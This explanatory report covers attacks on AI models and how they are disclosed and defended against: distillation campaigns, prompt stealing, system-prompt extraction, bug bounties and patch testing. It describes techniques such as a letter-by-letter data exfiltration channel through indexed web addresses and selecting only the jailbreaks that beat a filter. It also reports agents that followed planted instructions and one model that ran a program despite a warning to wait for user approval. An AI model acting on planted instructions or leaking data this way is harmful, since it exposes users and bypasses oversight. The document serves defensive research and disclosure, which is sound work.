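In February 2026, three US developers reported attempts to copy their models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gave the most detailed figures, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

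In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Music Business Worldwide: *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). By September the figures were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
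| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they do not rank the companies by how intensively they used Claude. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with the one in the June letter. Not every exchange produced a new example for a student model to imitate, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

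Some of these exchanges came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as those of its own Kimi models, and saved at least some of them for training. The requests included active passwords and surveillance data. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers who reach a model through an intermediary usually cannot verify which model is answering. Some companies that resell access to Claude also record their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, so copying a model can violate the privacy of people with no connection to either company.

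Three US security agencies made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's release in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

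*Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. Alibaba had not answered questions about the June letter when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic said in September that SenseTime had bought recorded conversations with Claude.

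China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' accusations. It described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic is also accused of copying, by music publishers who are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic argues that this was fair use.

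### Telling copying from heavy use

A single request made for distillation can look exactly like a normal one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompt looked suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Limits on individual accounts would not catch a copying campaign spread across many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily send. The provider has to find out which accounts belong together, and resellers make this harder by mixing requests from copiers with those of unrelated customers.

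Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses, synchronized timing and other details of the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggested a purpose beyond ordinary use.

Outsiders cannot check this evidence about who sent the requests without Anthropic's records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and has used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Even conclusive proof that a company collected Claude's answers would not show how much those answers improved its model. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected were enough for large gains in its own experiments, so a substantial effect is plausible, but the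 accused company's own research also contributes to its models. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that after US officials accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The US agencies nevertheless said in September that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

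Providers also have to act on uncertain evidence. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a copying campaign, and can require users to verify their identity when the evidence is weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies add that copiers already test for such changes.

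Safeguards against other kinds of misuse can also help protect a model from being copied. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards, and instead copied from Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

### Recovering the prompt behind a picture

People who sell image prompts usually advertise them with a sample picture and reveal the text only to buyers, so someone who can work out the prompt from the picture doesn't have to pay. Zhang cites figures showing that the top 50 sellers on the marketplace PromptBase together sold more than 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525, or about $4 each.

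A typical prompt names a subject and then adds modifiers, which specify the picture's style and quality. In one of Zhang's examples, the subject is a cozy treehouse in an ancient forest, and the modifiers include "diffuse lighting", "highly detailed" and the names of several artists. Buyers often pay for a prompt because they can reuse its modifiers with other subjects.

PromptStealer, a tool that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023), recovers the two parts separately:

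1. A captioning model, which turns a picture into a sentence, predicts the subject. Ordinary captioning models learn from real-world photographs and are not well suited to pictures in many artistic styles, so the team adapted the approach to generated art.
2. A classifier predicts which modifiers the prompt contained.
3. The software joins the subject and the modifiers into a complete prompt.

A recovered prompt is useful to a thief if it gives new pictures the same look as the original prompt does, even if the wording differs. Similarity between the pictures therefore matters more than similarity between the prompts.

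A classifier can choose only from the modifiers it was trained on, so it will miss a newly fashionable artist or an unusual phrase. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also criticizes PromptStealer for ignoring the images the recovered prompt produces. It proposes Prometheus, which extracts modifiers dynamically instead of relying on a fixed classifier.

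Sellers could try to mislead the classifier by making tiny changes to their sample pictures, as artists do with Glaze, but thieves could probably undo those changes too. Showing smaller or fewer samples would reveal less to thieves, but honest buyers would also know less about what they were getting.

### Why system prompts are a poor place for secrets

A chatbot's system prompt is easier to recover than an image prompt, because the model has the exact text in its input and can repeat it. Training the model to refuse makes this harder but not impossible. A filter that searches answers for the exact text can miss a paraphrase or a translation. To obtain Claude's hidden reasoning, one of the companies Anthropic investigated similarly asked for it in other languages. Users can also infer many of the instructions from how the chatbot behaves, even if it never repeats them.

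Developers should therefore write a system prompt assuming that users will eventually read it. Anyone who extracts the prompt can see any password it contains. If the prompt says that only managers may see salaries, but the salaries are in the model's input, the model may still reveal them to other users. Ordinary software should hold the password and check the user's permissions before passing any salaries to the model.

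## How flaws in AI models are reported and published

Researchers who find a way to attack a model usually tell its developer first and publish after an agreed or customary delay. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, comes from software security, where it has developed over about three decades. AI companies have adopted much of it, but many do not say whether they accept reports about flaws specific to AI, and some refuse them.

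### The path of a report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow violations of a policy on the safety, security or other effects of an AI system. The policy may be unwritten, and the flaw need not have harmed anyone yet. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

When a researcher notices that hidden text on a web page makes an assistant leak its user's email, the researcher first repeats the attack on test accounts to verify the flaw and records the model, version, date and product. Developers need these details because they offer the same model in many forms, and a flaw may appear in only some of them. For example, people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products.

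A researcher who finds a flaw notifies the developer by e-mail, through a form or through a platform such as HackerOne, which handles reports for many companies. The developer's staff triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, judging how serious it is and passing it to someone who can fix it. After the fix, the researcher or the developer publishes an account of the flaw. Software flaws often receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. OpenAI assigns these numbers to technical security flaws in its products but not to jailbreaks or hallucinations.

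Checking reports of flaws takes skilled staff, and AI has made it very easy to produce reports that look convincing. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software because most of the automated ones were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had announced in January that they were ending their own reward programme for a similar reason. Google's other programmes stayed open, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. The closures affected ordinary software, but invalid reports waste AI companies' staff time in the same way.

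### The 90-day custom

Without a deadline, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from researchers to software makers, adopted a policy of publishing flaws after 45 days. A 90-day limit spread after 2014, when Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and publishes the details after 90 days whether or not the maker has fixed them. Some researchers have applied the same limit to AI models, as Nasr and colleagues did with their attack on ChatGPT.

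Some deadlines for fixing reported flaws are getting shorter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will give other software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find, starting with flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. They will have 45 days to fix less serious flaws. Project Zero will shorten its limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

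Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. AI has weakened both assumptions. If another model can find the flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for 90 days mainly leaves users unprotected.

The evidence on whether AI has made fixing flaws faster is mixed. Anthropic has given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed its 90-day deadline. TechRadar describes an August 2026 test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3 per cent of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The patches improved when the AI had more background information.

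Anthropic's new deadlines cover flaws in other organizations' software. They do not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report in Claude.

### How model flaws differ from software bugs

A typical software bug has a definite cause in the code. Once developers can trigger it reliably, they can correct the code and check that the bug has gone. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an attack still works with probability p after a fix, the chance that it fails in all of n independent tests is

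(1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that still works 2 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of failing in all 100 tests a researcher runs. Users of a hosted model often cannot see when the developer has changed it. If an attack stops working, the researcher may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw, the developer changed the model for some other reason or the attack failed by chance.

A lasting fix may require retraining. A company can quickly block one prompt with a filter, but an attacker may find another that exploits the same weakness, and memorized text stays in the weights. Ninety days may be too short to retrain a large model, though it may be enough to change an API setting.

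One flaw may also affect many developers' models, because the models learn from similar data in similar ways. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. If a researcher publishes a transferable flaw as soon as one company has fixed it, the other companies' customers are exposed.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once other people have copied them, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a model can wait for a corrected version before publishing, but waiting will not make everyone install it.

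### What AI companies' policies cover

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies with substantial AI products handle reports from outsiders. They found no reporting channel at 96 (36 per cent). About 40 per cent offered rewards, 16 per cent had a policy but paid nothing, and the remaining 21 gave little more than a contact address.

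Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among developers of large models, 48 per cent mentioned them and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel. The table shows how the policies treated particular kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions in policies | Accepted | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
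| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of a few mentions, not of all 264 companies. The ten acceptances of prompt injection are 71 per cent of its mentions but correspond to less than 4 per cent of the companies studied. A company may also accept a flaw that its policy does not mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy does not mention AI.

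Companies most readily accept reports of flaws that expose customer data or company property. Piao and colleagues suggest this is why model extraction scores so highly. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first companies in the study to list such flaws as eligible in their policies, Google and Microsoft, did so only in 2023.

### Why companies exclude harmful content

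The most common reason companies gave for excluding an AI flaw was that it had no demonstrable effect on security. Eight companies gave this reason, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said they could not reproduce such problems reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI excludes model safety problems from its security programme because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

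Companies have a practical reason not to pay for every report of an objectionable chatbot answer. A reward programme needs a clear test of success, and almost anyone can get a chatbot to produce such an answer. If a company paid for them all, its staff would spend their time on reports that led to no specific repair.

Piao and colleagues object that companies giving these explanations effectively admit to selling products they cannot fix, at least not directly. They also compared the policies with 319 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports about such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news reports, so it probably overrepresents harms that are easy to see. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies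 at least track these problems and share data with outside researchers, but they do not conclude that companies should pay for all such reports.

Google's point about the user's own session is sound for a rude answer, which only the person who asked for it sees. It is much weaker for weapons instructions or a fake nude of a real person, because the harm falls on people outside the conversation. Longpre and Appel want companies to accept reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

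### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

Some companies now pay for a universal jailbreak only if it gets answers to most or all of a fixed list of dangerous questions. This gives staff a clear test and excludes trivial reports.

| Programme | Main target | Highest reward | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software and account flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection and other risks from agents | $7,500 | Anyone |
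| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Selected applicants |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Selected applicants |
| Google, AI products | Security flaws and some prompt attacks | $30,000 at launch in October 2025 | Anyone |

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. It now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It pays more for reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw because they help engineers find the cause.

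The safety programme, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, accepts flaws that do not count as security vulnerabilities. DIGIT gives its top reward as $7,500. To qualify, a prompt injection must work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check but excludes some serious attacks. If a malicious e-mail works 20 per cent of the time and an attacker sends ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is

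1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

This assumes the attempts are independent. A rule based on the success of a whole campaign would match the victim's risk more closely but would take longer to test.

OpenAI's safety programme doesn't cover ordinary jailbreaks, but the company pays for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards through a private programme. It doubled the reward to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's equivalent pays up to $35,000 on similar conditions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic also intends its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

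Anthropic added a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks when Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) explains that the company rates the severity of each technique, using criteria much like those in the scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Longpre and colleagues report that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts submissions about three of them in its reward programme. Google sends complaints about prohibited content to other channels.

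### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Many of the experiments that revealed flaws in AI models could break a company's terms of service. Longpre and Appel point out that the terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, these rules could cover measuring a hidden layer or collecting thousands of answers to search for memorized text. A researcher who fears a lawsuit or a closed account may skip the experiment or keep the results private.

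A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the others. In November 2025, OpenAI's rules extended this protection to research on model safety problems, even though its security programme did not pay for reports of them. Researchers had to use only their own accounts, avoid disrupting services and report flaws promptly. If they came across other people's data, they had to stop, report it and delete their copies.

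OpenAI also required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it authorized publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Researchers covered by OpenAI's safe harbour still needed permission after that period, whereas Project Zero publishes after 90 days regardless of what the software maker wants.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every developer of general-purpose AI offer a safe harbour and accept reports of a broad range of flaws. It also proposes a standard report form covering the system, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding how often it appears in response to relevant prompts, which would let developers tell common failures from rare ones.

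Their third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected organization, including companies that build products on the flawed model. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and consider requests for more time. No single developer would control that date, and researchers would not have to guess whose products contain the model.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several recipients

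Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases, to find out what a shared system would need. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers among them tried early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

The existing systems differed widely. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organization, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, among them Anthropic's but not OpenAI's or Google's. Only two included a question about whether the researcher had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what was urgent. The team also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose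 models might have the same flaw.

Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It works as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The form shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
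3. The researcher names the affected systems, and the software suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should know.
4. The software writes the report in a standard format that other programs can process.
5. The researcher chooses the recipients, and the software sends the report to them. Researchers can also download it and send it themselves.

Someone reporting a flaw shared by three chatbots would therefore fill out one form instead of three. The recipients still have to triage the report themselves, and some may ask for details the form did not collect.

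Sending a report more widely also means more people know about the flaw before anyone has fixed it. A central archive of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. Its creators have improved the form in response to testers' comments, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Testing for child abuse material

Researchers normally prove a flaw by showing what the model produced. Longpre and colleagues warn that when the output is child sexual abuse material, possessing or submitting it can be illegal, even if the images are synthetic and the purpose is to report a flaw. A company's safe harbour does not solve this problem, because a promise not to sue does not protect researchers from criminal prosecution.

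Only one of the 12 reporting forms, the AI Incident Database's, included guidance on such cases. Google directed researchers to its separate channel for illegal content. If a researcher using FLARE-AI indicates that a report involves child abuse material, the form blocks the ordinary submission and shows which authorities to contact.

Independent researchers therefore cannot measure this danger by generating thousands of outputs and counting the failures, as they do with other dangers. They have to rely on indirect methods, such as Thiel's comparison of LAION's links with known hashes, or on organizations that are legally allowed to examine the material. An image generator could have a serious flaw of this kind that no outsider can safely test for.

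### Incidents that companies must report by law

Researchers report flaws to developers, mostly voluntarily, while incident-reporting laws require companies to tell the authorities about certain serious events. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an example of such a law. The table also includes the Act's rule for the most capable general-purpose models and state laws from California and New York. The details of the state laws come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

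| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
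| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Most discoveries researchers make about models would not trigger these duties. California's law, for instance, covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A researcher who extracts a stranger's phone number from a chatbot has found a privacy flaw, which is not that kind of incident. If criminals used a flaw to cause a disaster, the developer might have to report the disaster within days, even if it had ignored a voluntary report of the flaw for months.

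FLARE-AI accepts reports of incidents as well as flaws, but it does not prepare the forms that regulators require. A company that receives a report through it still has to decide whether the law applies.

### Whether to publish the details

Publishing a flaw warns people who depend on the system, such as those who built products on Stable Diffusion without knowing the limits of its safety filter. It also lets other researchers check a claim, as Das, Zhang and Tramèr did with a popular test of membership inference.

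The prospect of publication also pressures companies to act. Longpre and colleagues cite a study by Arora and colleagues (2010), which found that disclosure made software makers about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study covered ordinary software, so it is weaker evidence about flaws that a developer can remove only by retraining a model, or not at all.

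The main argument against publishing details of a flaw is that attackers can use them. Tests by Timm and colleagues support this, since combinations of mostly public techniques still worked on Grok 4.5, though not on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Published attacks can therefore keep working for a long time against models whose developers do not respond to them, while other companies can use the same publications to strengthen their defences.

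Many researchers compromise by describing an attack and its success rate but withholding the working version. Lermen and colleagues did this with their agent for identifying anonymous users. This gives attackers less help, but other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Non-disclosure agreements in private reward programmes restrict publication further, and may leave the company as the only one able to tell the public how well its safeguards performed.

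How well secrecy protects against attacks depends on the attacker's skill. The UK AI Security Institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks suggests that highly skilled attackers may not need published instructions. Less skilled attackers gain more from a published prompt, particularly one that works on a model with public weights, because the developer can no longer fix every copy of the model.

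## How disclosed flaws change the design of defences

After researchers disclose a flaw, a developer can block the attack they described or remove the weakness that made it possible. Blocking the attack is usually quicker and protects users from anyone who copies the published method. But as long as the weakness remains, someone may find another way to exploit it.

### Blocking an exploit and removing a weakness

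In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack on it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about getting ChatGPT to leak text by having it repeat a word, illustrates the difference with SQL injection. A company could reject any request containing "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. This blocks one exploit, but attackers can achieve the same result in other ways. Keeping commands separate from data removes the vulnerability.

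The ChatGPT exploit was a request to repeat a word. The post identifies two weaknesses behind it: the model had memorized training text, and unusual input could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. A filter that looks for repeated words would fix neither weakness.

OpenAI's response did not cover every copy of the model. A journalist tried the attack again for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. GPT-3.5 kept repeating the word and leaked nothing when used through OpenAI's API, but it eventually switched to random text when used through Microsoft's cloud service. The journalist could not confirm that any of this text came from the training data. OpenAI also began treating requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words Forever Is Now a Terms of Service*. This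 rule does not change the model, though it may deter customers who want to keep their accounts.

### What developers changed after six disclosures

| What researchers disclosed | What developers changed | What the change removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leaked training text when asked to repeat a word | OpenAI stopped the request from working in its API | The cheapest known way to extract the text | The memorized text |
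| API settings revealed a model's last layer | OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs | Cheap recovery of the layer | Copying a model's abilities through its answers |
| Planted instructions made ChatGPT put private data into web addresses | OpenAI limited automatic visits to addresses in a public index | Addresses made up to carry a user's data | Signals sent through the choice of public addresses |
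| The sizes of encrypted pieces revealed a conversation's topic | OpenAI and Microsoft added random text to each piece | Exact sizes | Timing and approximate sizes |
| Buyers of expired domains could replace training pictures | Six datasets added hashes | Undetected replacement, for users who check the hashes | Pictures that were malicious from the start |
| A shared ChatGPT link could expose private conversations | OpenAI blocked the attack, and MathLive's developers corrected their code | The flaw itself | Nothing known |

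The most complete of the six changes fixed a mistake in ordinary code. Most of the others closed or narrowed one route of attack but left the underlying weakness in place. To remove that weakness, the developer would have had to retrain a model or give up a feature customers want, such as answers that appear word by word or an assistant that reads their email. There is no sign that any of the six changes removed anything from a trained model's weights.

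Blocking attacks only as people find them may work about as well as trying to predict them all if a single successful attack does little damage and the developer can respond quickly. It is a poor strategy when one successful attack causes lasting harm, for example by revealing someone's medical history.

### How long fixes last

Closing the routes through which data leaks one at a time can take years. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* gives the history of leaks through web addresses in ChatGPT. The blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing the chatbot from loading images. OpenAI added its first check in December 2023 but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps, and the blog's author found ways around it. OpenAI strengthened the protection around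 August 2025 and described the index of public addresses in January 2026.

The letter-by-letter method that the author described in 2023, and that ZombieAgent later used, still works if the addresses are in the index. The owner of a large website probably has 36 suitable addresses there already. With 4,096 addresses, each visit could convey 12 bits, or more than two characters. The author suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out anything long. The author also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features.

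*P2Patch* (2026) measured how often fixes fail in ordinary software. An automated system wrote patches that blocked a known exploit, and an AI agent then tried to exploit the same flaw in other ways, succeeding in 41 per cent of runs. The researchers confirmed each success by running the attack, but did not check whether it used a different route or a disguised version of the original one. In either case, a developer who tested only the original exploit would have accepted the patch.

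This has also happened outside the laboratory. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) reconstructed an incomplete fix in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents. The first patch closed the reported attack route but left a related one open, which later received its own CVE number and fix. Repeating the original attack would not have revealed the second route. Garware does not estimate how common such cases are.

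Many reported flaws are never fixed. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, 5 to 26 per cent of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers led to a fix. The share was similar before language models began finding flaws, so AI-written reports are not the only cause of the low rate.

There is less evidence about flaws in models. Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 that they had extracted whole books or parts of them from the companies' models. Three of the companies acknowledged the report, but 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems. By then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat window. Withdrawing a model ends attacks on it, but its successor may have memorized the same books, so someone has to test that model too.

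### What designers can learn from a disclosure

A disclosure may show that a developer had the wrong attacker in mind. Encryption protects a conversation from someone who tries to read the words, but not from someone who measures the traffic. Before McDonald and Bar Or tested this, another team had shown that the sizes of encrypted pieces reveal the lengths of tokens, and the internet company Cloudflare had responded by adding random padding. OpenAI and Microsoft followed only after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them. A flaw in one company's service is therefore a reason for other companies to check their own threat models.

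Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend different defences for different kinds of attacker. They recommend limiting queries and looking for unusual patterns to defend against someone who sends many queries and learns from the answers. They recommend labelling the sources of text and giving the model few permissions to defend against someone who controls a web page that the model will read. These defences have little in common, so a developer who misjudges the attacker may strengthen the wrong part of the system.

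A disclosed attack can also become a regression test, which developers repeat after every change to check that the old fault has not returned. The test should include variations of the attack, because a fix may block only the original wording. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of fixes that alter a model's internal activations, turns each successful jailbreak into 30 prompts: the original, 19 harmful variants (including paraphrases, translations and misspellings) and 10 harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent, so a fix that made the model refuse everything similar would fail on them.

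The same fix may work on one model and fail on another. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested patches for five agent skills, which are sets of instructions for particular tasks, on six models. Planted instructions succeeded in 13 of the 30 combinations before the patches and in 3 afterwards. In one of those 3, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's approval, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored this and ran the program immediately. In the other two, the patch had put the warning in a troubleshooting section, and the models took the harmful step without referring to it.

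Some disclosures provide a measurement that researchers can repeat on every new model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is an attempt to standardize such a measurement for jailbreaks. It tests a model with ordinary safety prompts, then with the same prompts after applying jailbreak techniques. The difference shows how much the attacks reduce the model's safety. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. The methods generally worked less well on newer models.

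Progress is not always steady, however. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive models' ability to write working code with their ability to write secure code. The gap between the two narrowed from the first to the newest models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, but it widened in between. The researchers saw this widening when they took 50 samples for each task, but not when they took only one.

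If attackers repeatedly get past one kind of protection, a developer may need to move protection to another layer. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* assumes that an attacker will sometimes persuade the agent. A separate safeguard therefore checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to an outside company or website. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task.

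In June 2026, OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to ordinary users. This stricter option limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. But planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT and make its answers less accurate, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026).

### Why defences should face adaptive attacks

A defence may do well against old attacks because its developers trained it on them, or because attackers designed them for a different system. The falling success rates in *JailMeter* could have either cause, or newer models could really be harder to attack. Testing with old methods cannot show which explanation is correct.

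Average success rates also don't account for attackers' ability to choose which jailbreaks they use. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a public collection, a success rate of 99 per cent. An attacker can try all 1,000, then use only the 10 that work. The filter might then stop almost none of this attacker's requests, even though it works as well as it did in the test.

In an adaptive evaluation, testers who know how a defence works design an attack on whatever it depends on, then revise the attack until it succeeds or they run out of time or money. If a filter looks for strange wording, for example, they search for harmful prompts that sound natural. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack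 success rates near zero.

Such evaluations are still uncommon. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences meant to keep a model's behaviour within its developer's rules. Five had faced a full adaptive evaluation, seven a partial one and eight none. Of all the defence studies in the review, 30 per cent included a commercial service, compared with 64 per cent of the studies of attacks and measurements.

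Some developers now automate the search for new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent so that engineers can block them before criminals use them. This tests the defence against more than a fixed list of attacks, but it can find only those that the automated attacker can generate.

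Defenders reply that adaptive evaluations can make a defence look weaker than it is in practice. Testers may have expert knowledge, large computing budgets and unlimited attempts, while most real attackers have none of these. A defence that makes an attack more expensive can therefore prevent harm even if a determined expert can defeat it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of the first success is

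cost = c / p

At $1 per attempt, lowering the success rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the average cost of a successful attack from $100 to $1,000. Closing accounts after failed attempts also raises this cost by making each attempt more expensive.

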